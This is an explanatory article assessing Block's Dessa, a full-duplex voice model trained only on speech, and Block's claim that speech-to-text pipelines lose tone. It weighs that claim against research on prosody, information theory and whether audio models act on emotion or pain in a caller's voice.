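# Block's case against speech-to-text voice pipelines in the Dessa launch

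## The Dessa launch and Block's argument

Dessa is an AI model for spoken conversation. Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced it on 23 October 2026. Many AI systems can already hold spoken conversations. Dessa is unusual, if Block's account is right, because Block trained it only on recordings of people talking, with no written text.

Most other voice systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that learns language by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Many of them transcribe the user's speech before the LLM processes it. Block objects that transcription keeps the words but loses the emotion, timing and delivery. Speech researchers call much of what is lost prosody, which means the pitch, loudness, rhythm and stress of speech.

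### The team, the announcement and access

Block announced the model, whose voice is supposed to feel like a person's, on a web page titled *Dessa*. The page credits the model to a "(very) small AI research lab" that reports directly to Jack Dorsey, Block's cofounder and chairman. Ragavan Thurairatnam leads the work, and the page lists six other researchers and five current or former interns. The lab's founders came from an earlier Dessa, a deep learning startup in Toronto that Square bought. The parent company changed its name from Square to Block in 2021 (Caffier, *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model*, 2026). In its statement on the purchase, Square noted that many people knew the startup for its work on detecting deepfakes, meaning forged audio and video, and that it had recently made its detection software open source.

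The general public cannot use Dessa. Block calls it a research preview and says it is giving early access to a small group of AI safety researchers to look for risks the team has not foreseen. The project page gives no date for a public release, according to EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Some journalists covering the launch, including Caffier, wrote that Block had "released" a model, which is true only in the sense of this limited early access. Block also says that Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip or better, but owning such a laptop does not give someone access to the model.

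Anyone outside Block and its invited researchers has to judge Dessa from recordings. Block's page has half a dozen captioned clips, in which Dessa does things like laugh mid-sentence and supply a forgotten film title, and Thurairatnam has posted more on X. Block describes the clips on its page as live and unsteered, but they are still a selection. Croucher (2026) calls them hand-picked in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, and The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) notes that every demonstration so far comes from Block. The clips show that Dessa can do these things at least once, but only Block and its invited researchers are in a position to know how often it fails.

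Block has published no paper or benchmark scores for Dessa, and little more information appeared in the weeks after the launch. A Taiwanese news report from 18 November, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), mainly covers Block's third-quarter results and Builderlab, a platform through which Block now sells its in-house AI tools to other businesses. It mentions Dessa in one clause, as a duplex speech model that Block had made public in late October. The same sentence mentions Square Kiosk, a self-service ordering machine with an AI voice for restaurants, but does not connect the two. The case for Dessa therefore still rests on the launch page, the clips and Block's accompanying argument.

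### Three ways to build a voice system

A short phone exchange illustrates the differences between voice systems that are relevant to Block's argument. Suppose a patient calls a clinic's automated line, and the system offers an appointment on Thursday. The patient says "Thursday", pauses for a second to think, and then says "is fine" in a voice tight with pain.

A **cascaded pipeline** handles this with three models in a row: speech recognition, a text language model, and speech synthesis. Before the system can reply, a small component called a turn detector has to judge, often from silence, that the patient has finished. It can mistake the pause after "Thursday" for the end of the turn. Uberti and Malkani, in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, an engineering account from OpenAI, explain that a detector cuts the user off if it guesses too soon and makes the reply feel sluggish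 if it guesses too late. A developer can make the detector wait longer, but that delays every reply, including replies to people who had plainly finished.

If the detector gets it right, the speech recogniser writes down "Thursday is fine". The language model receives the same three words it would have received from a cheerful patient and writes a reply such as "Great, see you then". The synthesis model reads this aloud brightly, because nothing in the text suggests another tone. No component has malfunctioned, but the patient's pain was in the sound of the voice, which the recogniser did not pass on.

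The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. OpenAI now says in *Introducing GPT-Live* that information could get lost between the models in that design and that the responses were "slow and stilted". Block's criticism of cascaded pipelines is not especially controversial, since a leading competitor makes it too.

A **speech-to-speech model** replaces the three models with one that takes in sound and produces sound. Typically, the system first converts the recording into audio tokens, a fixed set of codes that each stand for a short slice of sound. A language model can predict these tokens much as it predicts words. The tightness in the patient's voice may now reach the model that composes the answer. The reply could then include a question about whether Thursday is soon enough, though the tone could also have no effect on it.

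Many speech-to-speech models are still turn-based, so they wait for the user to finish before answering. For the patient on the phone, the pause after "Thursday" is then as much of a problem as before, because the system still has to determine whether the turn is over. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, ChatGPT's second voice system, Advanced Voice Mode, replaced the chain with a single model but still took turns.

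A **full-duplex** model can listen and speak at the same time, so it never has to make a final decision about whether the patient has finished. During the pause after "Thursday", the model can stay silent or murmur "mhmm" as a backchannel, a short sound that shows attention without taking the turn. If the patient gasps halfway through the reply, the model can stop speaking. The DeepLearning.AI article *One model talks, another one thinks* says that developers have spent years tuning silence thresholds and timers to better guess whether a speaker is done, and that full-duplex design makes this guess unnecessary. Block describes Dessa as full-duplex. GPT-Live, the family of models that took over ChatGPT's voice feature in July 2026, is also full-duplex.

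### The argument, step by step

Block's page is breezy launch copy, full of exclamation marks, and does not lay out its reasoning in order. Rearranged, the reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Voice AI turns speech into text. Block writes of "current voice AI" without exception: "It turns your voice into text".
2. Text cannot carry feeling, timing or delivery. Block lists emotion, sarcasm, laughter, a frustrated sigh and a voice cracking with sadness, and concludes: "Run speech through text and all of that is gone".
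3. Systems that work through text therefore answer badly and may do harm. To the user they feel "stilted, slow and, worst of all, annoying", and Block adds that they are "potentially dangerous", giving the case of a person in serious pain while the voice AI just keeps going.
4. A model should therefore learn from sound alone. Block says that it trained Dessa "from scratch on nothing but human conversation".

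The third step follows from the first two. If only a plain transcript reaches the language model, two recordings with the same transcript give it the same input, so the model cannot tell the patient in pain from the cheerful one, however capable it is. The inference doesn't settle how much information a transcript loses or whether a richer transcript could keep some of it, which are factual questions about speech.

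The last step is weaker. If text loses the tone of voice, then the model that composes the answer should receive sound, but this doesn't show what the model should be trained on. A developer could train a model on books and then on thousands of hours of recorded conversation, and during the phone call that model would process the patient's voice directly, without a transcript.

Block does not explicitly say that voice AI should be built without text. It gives three reasons for the project: curiosity, better understanding between people and AI, and safety. The decision to do without text comes mostly from curiosity. Babies learn to talk before they can read, and the team wanted to see whether a model could do the same. That is a good reason to run an experiment, but a much weaker reason to think that other companies are building voice AI the wrong way. Yet a reader who goes straight from Block's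 complaint about transcripts to its boast about training will easily take the complaint as the reason for training without text.

### Three complaints in one

Block's page mixes separate complaints, sometimes within a sentence. Block writes that today's voice AI "flattens what we say into text and can't keep up with human timing". Those two faults have different remedies, and the objection to training on text is a third complaint.

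The complaint about text as a channel concerns what passes between the user and the answering model during a conversation. A speech-to-speech model addresses it by letting the user and model exchange sound, whatever data the model was trained on.

Whether a voice system waits for the user to finish depends on when it is allowed to speak and has little to do with transcripts. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model for sound and still waited. The remedy is full-duplex design, which lets the system listen and speak at the same time.

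Training on text, finally, concerns the data a model learned from before anyone spoke to it. The remedy, if one is needed, is a textless model, a speech model trained without any written text or transcripts. Such a model would not necessarily respond quickly, since a developer could still make it wait for two seconds of silence before every reply.

GPT-Live-1 shows that a system can answer some of the complaints without answering all of them. It is a single model that listens and speaks at the same time, which answers the complaint about turns and, at least in its direct exchanges with the user, the complaint about the channel. But OpenAI still uses text. OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, a safety document on the models, describes the training data only in general terms, as diverse datasets that include publicly available information from the internet, and likens it to the data behind the company's other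 models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that GPT-Live also delegates complex tasks to GPT-5.5, a separate reasoning model that runs in the background. The fast voice model keeps the conversation going while the slower model works. If the question is passed on as text, some of the loss that Block describes could return at that point.

Block says Dessa addresses all three complaints at once, which makes it an interesting experiment but a poor test of any one of them. Block has posted a clip in which Dessa talks with GPT-Live-1, and Caffier found that ChatGPT sounded "downright robotic" beside Dessa. Even if most listeners agree, the difference might come from the absence of text in Dessa's training, but it might equally come from the kind of recordings Block used, the way OpenAI tuned its voice, or Block's choice of clip. Separating these causes would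 require training two otherwise similar full-duplex models, one with text and one without, and comparing them. Block has published no such comparison.

### What "current voice AI" covers

Block's description of "current voice AI" is false if the phrase is taken literally to mean every voice product in use in October 2026. The best-known exception is ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reported in July that GPT-Live-1 mini would replace Advanced Voice Mode by default, with the larger GPT-Live-1 for paid plans. Even free users had therefore been talking to a full-duplex model for about three months when Block announced Dessa. Block almost certainly knew this, since GPT-Live-1 is the other voice in one of its own clips. Further down the page, Block refers instead to "most voice AI", which is much easier to defend.

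The description best fits a less visible part of the market, the voice agents that businesses use on their phone lines and service desks. *VISAGENT* (2026), an October paper on a system that connects callers to many separate service agents, says that conventional voice-based service systems "typically" use a cascaded architecture, with separate components for recognising speech, understanding it, managing the dialogue and speaking the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* similarly describes the older kind of voice agent as a chain of separate models that transcribe the caller, work out a reply and speak it, with a delay at each handoff. It quotes a customer that handles patient conversations, which moved from a cascaded build to GPT-Live-1, removed 23,000 lines of code and said it had simplified its code base by 80%.

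This is decent evidence that cascaded pipelines were still common in 2026, but there seems to be no public count of commercial voice agents by type of design. *VISAGENT* makes a general remark in a survey of related work, and OpenAI has a product to sell to anyone who still runs a pipeline. "Most" may well be right for business phone lines, but nobody has shown it for voice AI as a whole, and the answer would depend on whether one counts products, companies or hours of conversation.

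Businesses also have practical reasons to keep their pipelines. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that take in sound with pipelines built around the same underlying language model, so that any difference came from the handling of speech rather than from a better LLM. For tasks that need only the words, the paper favours pipelines for their performance and their modularity, which lets a company swap in a better speech recogniser without changing the rest. The pipelines also did better in background noise. Booking an appointment can largely be done from the words alone, but noticing that a patient is in pain takes more than that, so a clinic that wants both has to choose between the two designs.

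The same paper also complicates Block's description because one of the models it tested, Ultravox, takes in sound directly yet behaved almost indistinguishably from the matching pipeline. A buyer who replaces a cascaded pipeline with a model like that removes the transcript as a separate step, but the new model may still reply "Great, see you then" to the patient with the tight voice.

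## What is lost when speech becomes text

Block illustrates the loss with a sentence for the reader to say aloud: "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code". (CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its graphics chips.) The meaning changes with the word that the speaker stresses. Block does not spell out the meanings, but they are roughly these:

| Stressed word | What the speaker suggests |
|---|---|
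| I | Someone else said it. |
| didn't | You claim I said it, and you are wrong. |
| say | I may have thought it or hinted at it. |
| she | I said that someone stole it, but I didn't mean her. |
| stole | I said she had it, perhaps because she borrowed it. |
| my | I said she stole someone else's. |
| CUDA | I said she stole some other code of mine. |
| code | I said she stole something else to do with CUDA, perhaps my textbook. |

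Most listeners pick up the intended meaning without effort. They might ask who did steal the code if the speaker stresses "she," or how she got it if the speaker stresses "stole."

### One sentence through a cascaded pipeline

Suppose a user stresses "she" when he says the sentence to a cascaded pipeline. He sounds irritated because the wrong colleague is in trouble.

The microphone turns the changing air pressure into a long list of numbers. That recording still contains nearly everything a listener in the room could have used to tell which word was stressed.

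The speech recogniser converts the numbers into eight words. If it makes a mistake, perhaps "could a code" for "CUDA code", the later models have no recording to check it against. Even a perfect transcript leaves out the stress on words, their speed, the pauses between them and the speaker's irritation. Some recognisers add punctuation, so a question mark may preserve a rising tone, but no ordinary punctuation mark indicates irritation.

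The language model receives the eight words and the text of the conversation so far, which may help. If the user complained a minute ago that everyone thinks he accused Priya, stress on "she" is a likely reading. Without such a clue, the model has the same input for all eight readings, and a reply such as "So you didn't accuse her" will suit some of them better than others.

The synthesiser receives only that reply and must choose the pitch, loudness and length of every word in it. "So you didn't accuse her" shows understanding when spoken gently, but with a heavy "didn't" and a rising tone it sounds like disbelief, which would annoy this user further. Unless a note about delivery comes with the text, the synthesiser has to guess, and it will often produce a bland delivery that is good enough.

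### What the data processing inequality proves

A theorem called the data processing inequality makes part of Block's complaint exact. Call the recording A, the transcript T and the speaker's feeling E. The mutual information I(E;A) is the amount by which hearing the recording reduces uncertainty about the feeling. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(E;T) is the same quantity for someone who only reads the transcript. If the recogniser makes T from A alone, then

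I(E;T) ≤ I(E;A)

In plain words, a transcript cannot reveal more about the feeling than the recording it came from. Someone who already has the recording learns nothing further about the feeling from a transcript computed from it. The information in the recording therefore splits into two parts:

I(E;A) = I(E;T) + I(E;A|T)

The last term, which can't be negative, is the loss. It measures how much someone who has read the transcript could still learn about the feeling from the recording.

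The loss can be zero, because words also reveal feelings. If half of a clinic's callers are in distress and half are calm, the caller's state amounts to one bit. The transcript preserves the whole bit if every distressed caller says "I can't bear this" and every calm one says "Thursday is fine". If they all say "Thursday is fine", the transcript preserves none of it, and the clinic loses whatever the voices would have revealed. The inequality holds in both cases and proves that converting speech to text can't add information about the feeling, but the size of the loss has to be measured.

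*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* uses the term "acoustic surplus" for the information about a task's correct answer that is in the speech but missing from the transcript. The paper predicts that this surplus will be close to zero for sorting news stories by topic and larger for recognising emotion or sarcasm.

The theorem applies whenever a system computes one thing from another, so it also applies when a speech-to-speech model converts a recording into audio tokens. Crude tokens could preserve less about a caller's distress than a well-annotated transcript.

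### Thousands of times more bytes

Block also writes that a spoken word takes "thousands of times more bytes" than the same word in text. The arithmetic supports this. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings with 24,000 samples a second, or 48,000 bytes a second at two bytes a sample. At 150 words a minute, the average word lasts 0.4 seconds and takes 19,200 bytes. The same word in text takes about six bytes, for five letters and a space, so the recording is about 3,200 times as large.

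Block has not published the format of its recordings, but the claim holds under other reasonable assumptions. At 16,000 samples a second, also a common rate for speech models, the ratio is still about 2,100 to one. The ratio would be far smaller, though, for the compressed audio used in internet calls, which keeps both the words and the tone.

Compression works so well because most of the bytes in a raw recording have little to do with meaning. The recording stores the exact shape of a pressure wave, including the echo of the room and the hum of a fridge. Neighbouring samples are mostly very similar, and a second of silence takes 48,000 bytes, as many as a second of speech.

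*Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, gives an average of around six syllables a second across spoken languages. Faster languages tend to pack less information into each syllable, so speech conveys an estimated 35 to 40 bits a second overall. The raw recording uses 384,000 bits a second, roughly ten thousand times as many. The estimate is based on the variety of syllables, so it leaves out most of what tone adds, but even if tone doubled it, the recording would still use about 5,000 bits for each bit conveyed.

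Text is also redundant, though much less so than speech. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of English texts. The results imply that English carries about 1.2 to 1.4 bits of information per character, so a six-byte word takes up 48 bits but carries only about eight bits of information.

Block brings up bytes to explain why training a model on sound was hard, and the comparison is good for that purpose, because a model without text has to find the words among all those numbers. But Block also complains on the same page that voice AI "throws away an incredible amount of information", and a reader could easily take the bytes as a measure of that loss, which they greatly overstate.

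### What the words already give away

A better measure starts from how much of the missing tone a reader could have predicted. Wolf and colleagues tested this on 585 hours of English audiobooks with 2,456 speakers. They measured features of each word, such as its loudness, length, pitch and any pause after it, then trained language models to predict these features from the text.

The text provided information about every feature. Models given the words on both sides gained about 0.7 bits of information about how strongly a word stood out from the three before it, more than twice what they gained from the word alone. A synthesiser can therefore correctly reproduce much of a sentence's ordinary melody from the text alone.

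No model could predict the prosody completely, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that the unpredicted part could limit the performance of any system that has to generate speech from text. Audiobooks are also an easy test for such a system, because the narrators read from the same text as the models, including the punctuation. The unpredicted part may well be larger in spontaneous conversation. The study doesn't show whether this part matters to anyone, since it might express feelings or just reflect incidental breathing and habit.

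### What prosody adds about emotion, sarcasm and questions

*What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a largely overlapping team, examines what the remainder is about. The team trained one set of models to classify sentences from the transcript and another to classify them from the recording, then estimated how many bits of uncertainty about the right answer each removed. The difference between those two amounts is an estimate of I(E;A|T), the loss in the equation above.

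The sarcasm test used 690 clips from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. The recording gave 0.20 bits more information than the words. The emotion test used podcast speech with ten possible labels, and there the recording gave 0.46 bits more. In both tests the sound carried more than ten times as much information as the words, which were nearly useless by themselves. For example, a transcript of the sentence "I really love this place!" alone doesn't show whether the speaker is sincere or sarcastic.

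For telling questions from other sentences, the sound carried only about 2.4 times as much information as the words, because English questions usually have their own word order. The sound added 0.38 bits, which implies roughly 0.65 bits for the sound and 0.27 for the words. Much of the extra information comes from sentences like "You're leaving already?", where only the tone marks the question. The experiment removed all question marks from the transcripts, so a real recogniser that prints them could preserve some of the missing 0.38 bits.

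These figures are the best available support for Block's complaint, though they probably exaggerate the loss for a modern pipeline. The text models were from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019, and Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might extract more from the words. Each model also received only a single sentence, without the surrounding conversation. The recordings also contained sounds other than prosody, which in a television comedy can include the audience's laughter.

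The age of the text models probably isn't the whole explanation, at least for sarcasm. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* ran a pipeline with a newer language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 690 clips. The pipeline was right 60.0% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

Yadavalli and colleagues' audio models removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about sarcasm, and about the same share for emotion. Facial expressions and the earlier conversation might remove some of the rest, and so might better models.

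### Where prosody adds little

For some purposes, a transcript seems to lose almost nothing. Min, Warstadt and colleagues (*Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, 2026) tried to predict the grammatical structure of English sentences from how long each word took to say and the pauses between words. They used 298,000 sentences from video calls between strangers and 44,000 from audiobooks. Timing alone reduced uncertainty about the structure by up to 10.2%, but it brought no measurable improvement once a model had the words.

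Min and colleagues compare prosody to an error-correcting code, which deliberately repeats information so that a receiver can repair a damaged message. On this view, the pause at the end of a phrase mostly repeats what the words already show, and it becomes useful when the listener has missed a word. However, the study left out pitch and loudness, and several of its estimates of the information that timing adds to the words came out below zero, which is impossible for the true value. This suggests that the models combined words with timing poorly, so the study might have missed a small contribution.

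### What prosody adds about emphasis

A plain transcript does worst at conveying emphasis. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) uses 101 sentences whose meaning changes depending on which words are stressed. The paper's example, "I didn't say she stole the money", closely resembles Block's. A professional actor recorded each sentence in two or three ways, making 218 recordings. People and models taking the test then chose between two interpretations of each recording.

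Human listeners chose correctly 92.6% of the time, and a majority vote of three was correct 96.0% of the time. A pipeline that uses a plain transcript has to give the same answer for two recordings that differ only in stress, so it gets one right and one wrong however good its language model is. The test includes only sentences whose meaning depends on stress, so it shows how bad the loss can be but not how often it matters in conversation.

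### Writing the tone into the transcript

A defender of pipelines could reply that a transcript can record more than the words. The recogniser could output "I didn't say SHE stole my CUDA code", with a note that the speaker sounds irritated. If T′ is the transcript with such notes and T is the plain one, then I(E;T) ≤ I(E;T′) ≤ I(E;A). The notes can reduce the loss, and would remove it if they captured everything relevant.

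Adding stress marks to a transcript works well for conveying emphasis. Yosha and colleagues used a recogniser called WhiStress, which marks the stressed words, and passed its output to the text version of GPT-4o. This pipeline scored 83.4%, well above the roughly 50% achievable from a plain transcript, and beat every existing audio model in the comparison. A model the team trained specially for the task scored 86.2%. GPT-4o also reached 86.2% when given perfect stress marks, so WhiStress's marking mistakes lowered its score by less than three points.

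Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker language model, scored lower with the same stress marks, at 73.3% when they were correct and 65.5% when they came from WhiStress. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had the recording, reached 98.1% with the correct words and stress marks. A few marks in the text seem nearly enough to convey this kind of meaning to a good model.

WhiStress marks stressed words less accurately outside a studio test. On the actor's recordings, its F1 score, which combines the share of stressed words it found with the share of its marks that were correct, was 88.3. On Expresso, an existing collection of expressive speech, the score fell to 68.9, mainly because WhiStress marked too many words.

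Emotion is a more difficult case. In *Beyond Text*, Hu and Choi (2026) added a short description of the voice to each line of dialogue from recordings by ten actors. The description covered volume, pitch and speed, and how much each varied, using grades from "very low" to "very high". They then trained language models to choose among six emotions. Adding the description raised the score by 3.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 72.1 with or without it.

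Hu and Choi suggest that the largest model could partly infer the tone from the language. That is plausible, because the models also saw up to twelve earlier lines of the conversation. Yadavalli and colleagues' experiment lacked this kind of context, which may explain why it found the words nearly useless for identifying emotion while Hu and Choi found them fairly good. The actors' material probably matters too, since scripted scenes and emotional prompts encourage people to say what they feel.

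But another of Hu and Choi's results suggests that the descriptions may also have been too crude to help. They had the models rate how pleasant each feeling was and how much energy it had. Their best model scored 0.782 on pleasantness, where 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings, and this was better than earlier systems had done. It scored only 0.465 on energy, while an earlier system that worked directly with acoustic measurements as well as text had reached 0.736. Words can show that someone is unhappy but give little idea of how agitated they are. Human raters agreed much less about energy than about pleasantness, which limits any model's score, but that was also true for the earlier system.

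Marking pauses in transcripts has given mixed results. *Read to Hear* (2025) scored people's pronunciation and fluency by giving a language model transcripts with notes such as "0.12s pause". *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that the method's fluency scores correlated with human scores at 0.650, or 0.784 when combined with a separately trained scoring system. It also compared three ways of writing pauses into the prompt and found that the choice made no difference to the language model's fluency scores.

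Annotating a transcript doesn't help if its words are wrong, and *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports that recognisers generally make more word errors on emotional speech than on neutral speech. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) measured a word error rate of 32.38% on a set of emotional television dialogue. The paper also compared two ways of classifying emotion. In four of the six set-ups that used text, the method that did better with perfect transcripts did worse with a speech recogniser's transcripts. A test that starts from a perfect transcript may therefore be a poor guide to how a pipeline performs in use.

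A developer can also send part of the sound along with the transcript. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a model that receives text and prosody embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise how the speaker said the words. In the paper's tests, the transcript carried most of the meaning and the embeddings supplied information about the voice. This design still depends on text, though it is more than a plain pipeline, so developers have more options than Block's contrast between transcripts and pure sound suggests.

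### Steering the reply with tags

At the other end of the pipeline, the language model can add instructions for the synthesiser, such as to use a sympathetic tone or stress a particular word.

Yosha and colleagues needed thousands of sentences with stress on a chosen word, so they put asterisks around the word and gave the text to OpenAI's speech synthesiser. They chose this method because it sounded more natural than editing the pitch and loudness directly, but the synthesiser often stressed the wrong word or none at all. Only 1,311 of 4,400 recordings, about 30%, passed an automatic check with WhiStress. The check also makes mistakes, but a small test with human listeners supported it. The listeners picked the intended meaning 83% of the time for recordings that had passed and 63% of the time for those that had not.

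Most current speech synthesis tools are better at setting the mood of a whole sentence than at varying the delivery within it. *Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis* (2026) says that recent synthesisers built on language models sound very natural and can apply a style to a whole utterance, but lack precise control within it. Older markup systems offer that control but typically require expert annotation, rules for each language or changes to the synthesiser. The paper's method automatically extracts prosody marks from recordings and trains an existing synthesiser to follow them, so this limit may not last.

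Fixed lists of tags have a different problem because someone has to decide in advance what a voice can express. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (2026) uses a list of 20 emotions to produce training dialogues for expressive speech. Each line gets one emotion at normal or high strength, which allows 40 combinations. The instructions forbid mixed emotions and words such as "slightly", and give "Barely holding back anger" as an example of what not to write. This is a sensible way to keep training data tidy, but people often hold back anger, and many will do so on customer service calls.

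Some synthesisers do not use the fixed list. Fish S2, which *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) examines, accepts free-form instructions in square brackets. It learned to follow them from captions written by an audio-captioning model, so how well it follows an instruction depends partly on how well that model described voices.

Hu and Choi's models had to choose among happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated, with no label for pain. If a patient said "Thursday is fine" in a voice tight with pain, a pipeline with those labels might mark the patient as sad or frustrated, and the language model would have no basis for questioning the label. A free-form note such as "voice tight, possibly in pain" would fit easily into a transcript, and a language model could respond to it by asking whether Thursday is soon enough. But it is difficult to build a component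 that can detect pain in a voice and write that note.

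## Whether models that take in sound respond to tone

A speech-to-speech model receives the pain in a patient's voice along with the words, but this helps the patient only if it affects the reply. Block writes that "the most powerful AIs in the world can't hear how you feel" and blames the conversion of speech into text. But several of the most powerful models can take in sound directly, so researchers can test whether a speaker's tone affects their replies.

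### Pain in the voice

Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, tested a situation close to that of the patient on the phone. They used recordings of 51 people who had a hand in either near-freezing or warm water. The speakers read neutral sentences aloud and stated their pain level on a scale from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues counted any rating of 4 or more as pain, then asked seven models, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each speaker was in pain.

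When the speakers stated their ratings, the models scored between 89.1% and 99.7%. On the neutral sentences they scored between 48.1% and 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. Most models answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence. gpt-realtime instead reported pain in 85% of the recordings from people who were not in pain.

Li and colleagues give no human score for this task, and a receptionist might well miss this kind of pain too. But the recordings do contain some evidence of it, since a simple classifier using 88 measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch, reached 65.7%.

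The neutral sentences show that these models were relying on the words, though the spoken ratings alone would have made them look excellent at recognising pain. In most good tests of tone, researchers similarly keep the words fixed while the voice changes, or use recordings in which the words and the voice conflict. They then compare the model with a system that has only the transcript. If the two do equally well, the model has gained nothing from the sound. Human listeners are a useful second comparison, because it is unreasonable to expect a model to detect a feeling that people can't hear.

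### Recognising tone when asked

In the simplest tests, a model has to identify what the voice conveys. Yosha and colleagues used sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, assembled 7,939 questions about emotion. In some of the recordings, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions, and others contain only sounds such as laughs and sighs. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* tested four models on sarcasm, using the 690 television clips. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, used a speech synthesiser to produce 353 questions and instructions, each in a neutral and a frustrated voice.

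| What the model has to identify | Guessing | Models given the sound | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning implied by stress (Yosha and colleagues) | 50% | 49.5–77.5% | People: 92.6% |
| The emotion in a neutral sentence (Chen and colleagues) | 12.5% | 16.5–34.9% | Always choosing the commonest emotion: 16.9% |
| The emotion in a laugh or sigh (Chen and colleagues) | 12.5% | 15.7–22.7% | Always choosing the commonest emotion: 32.6% |
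| Sarcasm (*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*) | 50% | 52.8–68.1% | Pipeline with a plain transcript: 60.0% |
| Mild frustration (Luo and colleagues) | 50% | 48–50% | People: 65.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on stress, scoring about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the human score. Five of the eight existing models in that test scored below 57%. Because Gemini did so well when given correct stress marks, its main difficulty was finding the stressed words. When Yosha and colleagues asked it to list them, it found 75% of the stressed words, but only 36% of the words it listed were stressed.

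Chen and colleagues also gave the models a transcript alongside each recording. For the neutral sentences, the transcript added nothing useful because the words were the same whatever the emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro still improved from 34.9% to 41.7%, but Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. The neutral words probably led it to answer "neutral" more often.

In the sarcasm test, only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly beat the pipeline. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* also tested how well the models identified seven emotions in 2,610 lines from the television series *Friends*. Gemini and the pipeline, whose language model received only a transcript, both scored about 52%, while the three open models scored between 30% and 44%. The pipeline's language model was different from theirs, which may explain part of the gap.

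The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, but Luo and colleagues tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the wording was neutral, none of the eight models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of recordings. The frustration was mild, and people also found it difficult to detect, labelling 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. Seven of the eight models detected strong, acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips. Current models can evidently recognise an obvious feeling in the voice, though they often miss a subtle one. All the frustrated voices came from one synthesiser, so frustration in real users might be easier or harder to detect.

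### Changing the reply

A model that can name a feeling when asked may still ignore it in conversation. Ignoring it is often right, since a frustrated user who asks for the square root of 144 still needs the answer 12. Luo and colleagues found that a frustrated voice had no detectable effect on the accuracy of seven of their eight models. That is reassuring about the answers, but a model that didn't detect the frustration would produce the same result. A better test uses cases where the right reply depends on tone.

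Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, built a test of this kind from 183 scenarios in 14 sectors, including healthcare, banking and emergency services. In each, a caller makes a request and the system must choose an action from a menu. Versions of the call have the same words but different sound, and in nearly all the scenarios the right action changes with the sound. The differences include emotions, background noises, second voices and children's voices.

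One call is almost the same as the clinic example. The caller asks for an appointment in a strained voice, and the right action is to refer the call to a clinician. None of the 28 systems referred it, and 27 booked the appointment. When Mangla separately asked the four leading systems how the caller sounded, none identified the strain.

The same four systems failed differently on another call, in which a customer agrees to have their electricity or gas disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four could identify the monitor when asked, but three still scheduled the disconnection. The right action was to put a hold on the account, and the fourth system did not do that either.

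Mangla measured whether a system acted on sound by running it on both the recording and the exact transcript. He then did the same with a pipeline whose language model never receives the recording. If A is a system's score with the recording and T is its score with the transcript, the gain from sound is

(A − T) for the system, minus (A − T) for the pipeline.

The subtraction removes changes caused only by transcription, such as a misheard number. Of the 23 systems that could also work from a transcript, 11 had a gain clearly above zero. Only one of the seven commercial agents designed for live conversation had such a gain, and neither of the two OpenAI systems did. On calls with an audible clue, the median system scored 0.34 out of 1, the same as the pipeline. About 20 volunteers who chose from the same menus scored 0.61 on the calls they answered.

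For the leading systems, deciding what to do was a bigger problem than recognising the clue. Mangla estimates that perfect recognition would have raised their scores by 0.04 and perfect decisions by 0.28. When the systems recognised panic, gasping or grief, they took the routine action in only 6% of calls, compared with 52% when they recognised quieter states such as confusion and resignation. In one call, a sobbing customer offers a debt collector forty dollars and says it is everything they have until Friday. All four systems identified the sobbing, but three took the payment.

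Some of these failures may come from missing instructions. The leading systems gained 0.33 from hearing emotional speech when the scenario stated what to do if the caller sounded a certain way, but nothing detectable when it didn't. A business could fix part of the problem by writing better instructions. But the volunteers did better than most systems without seeing any of the rules, although the game told them that the caller's voice mattered.

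Results for individual calls in this test deserve some caution. Almost all the speech was synthetic, and nobody had checked whether a person could hear the intended clue in 247 of the 309 scored versions. An automated judge approved those recordings, but it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips that Mangla used to check it. The patient's voice, for example, may not have sounded very strained.

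### Replying in a fitting tone

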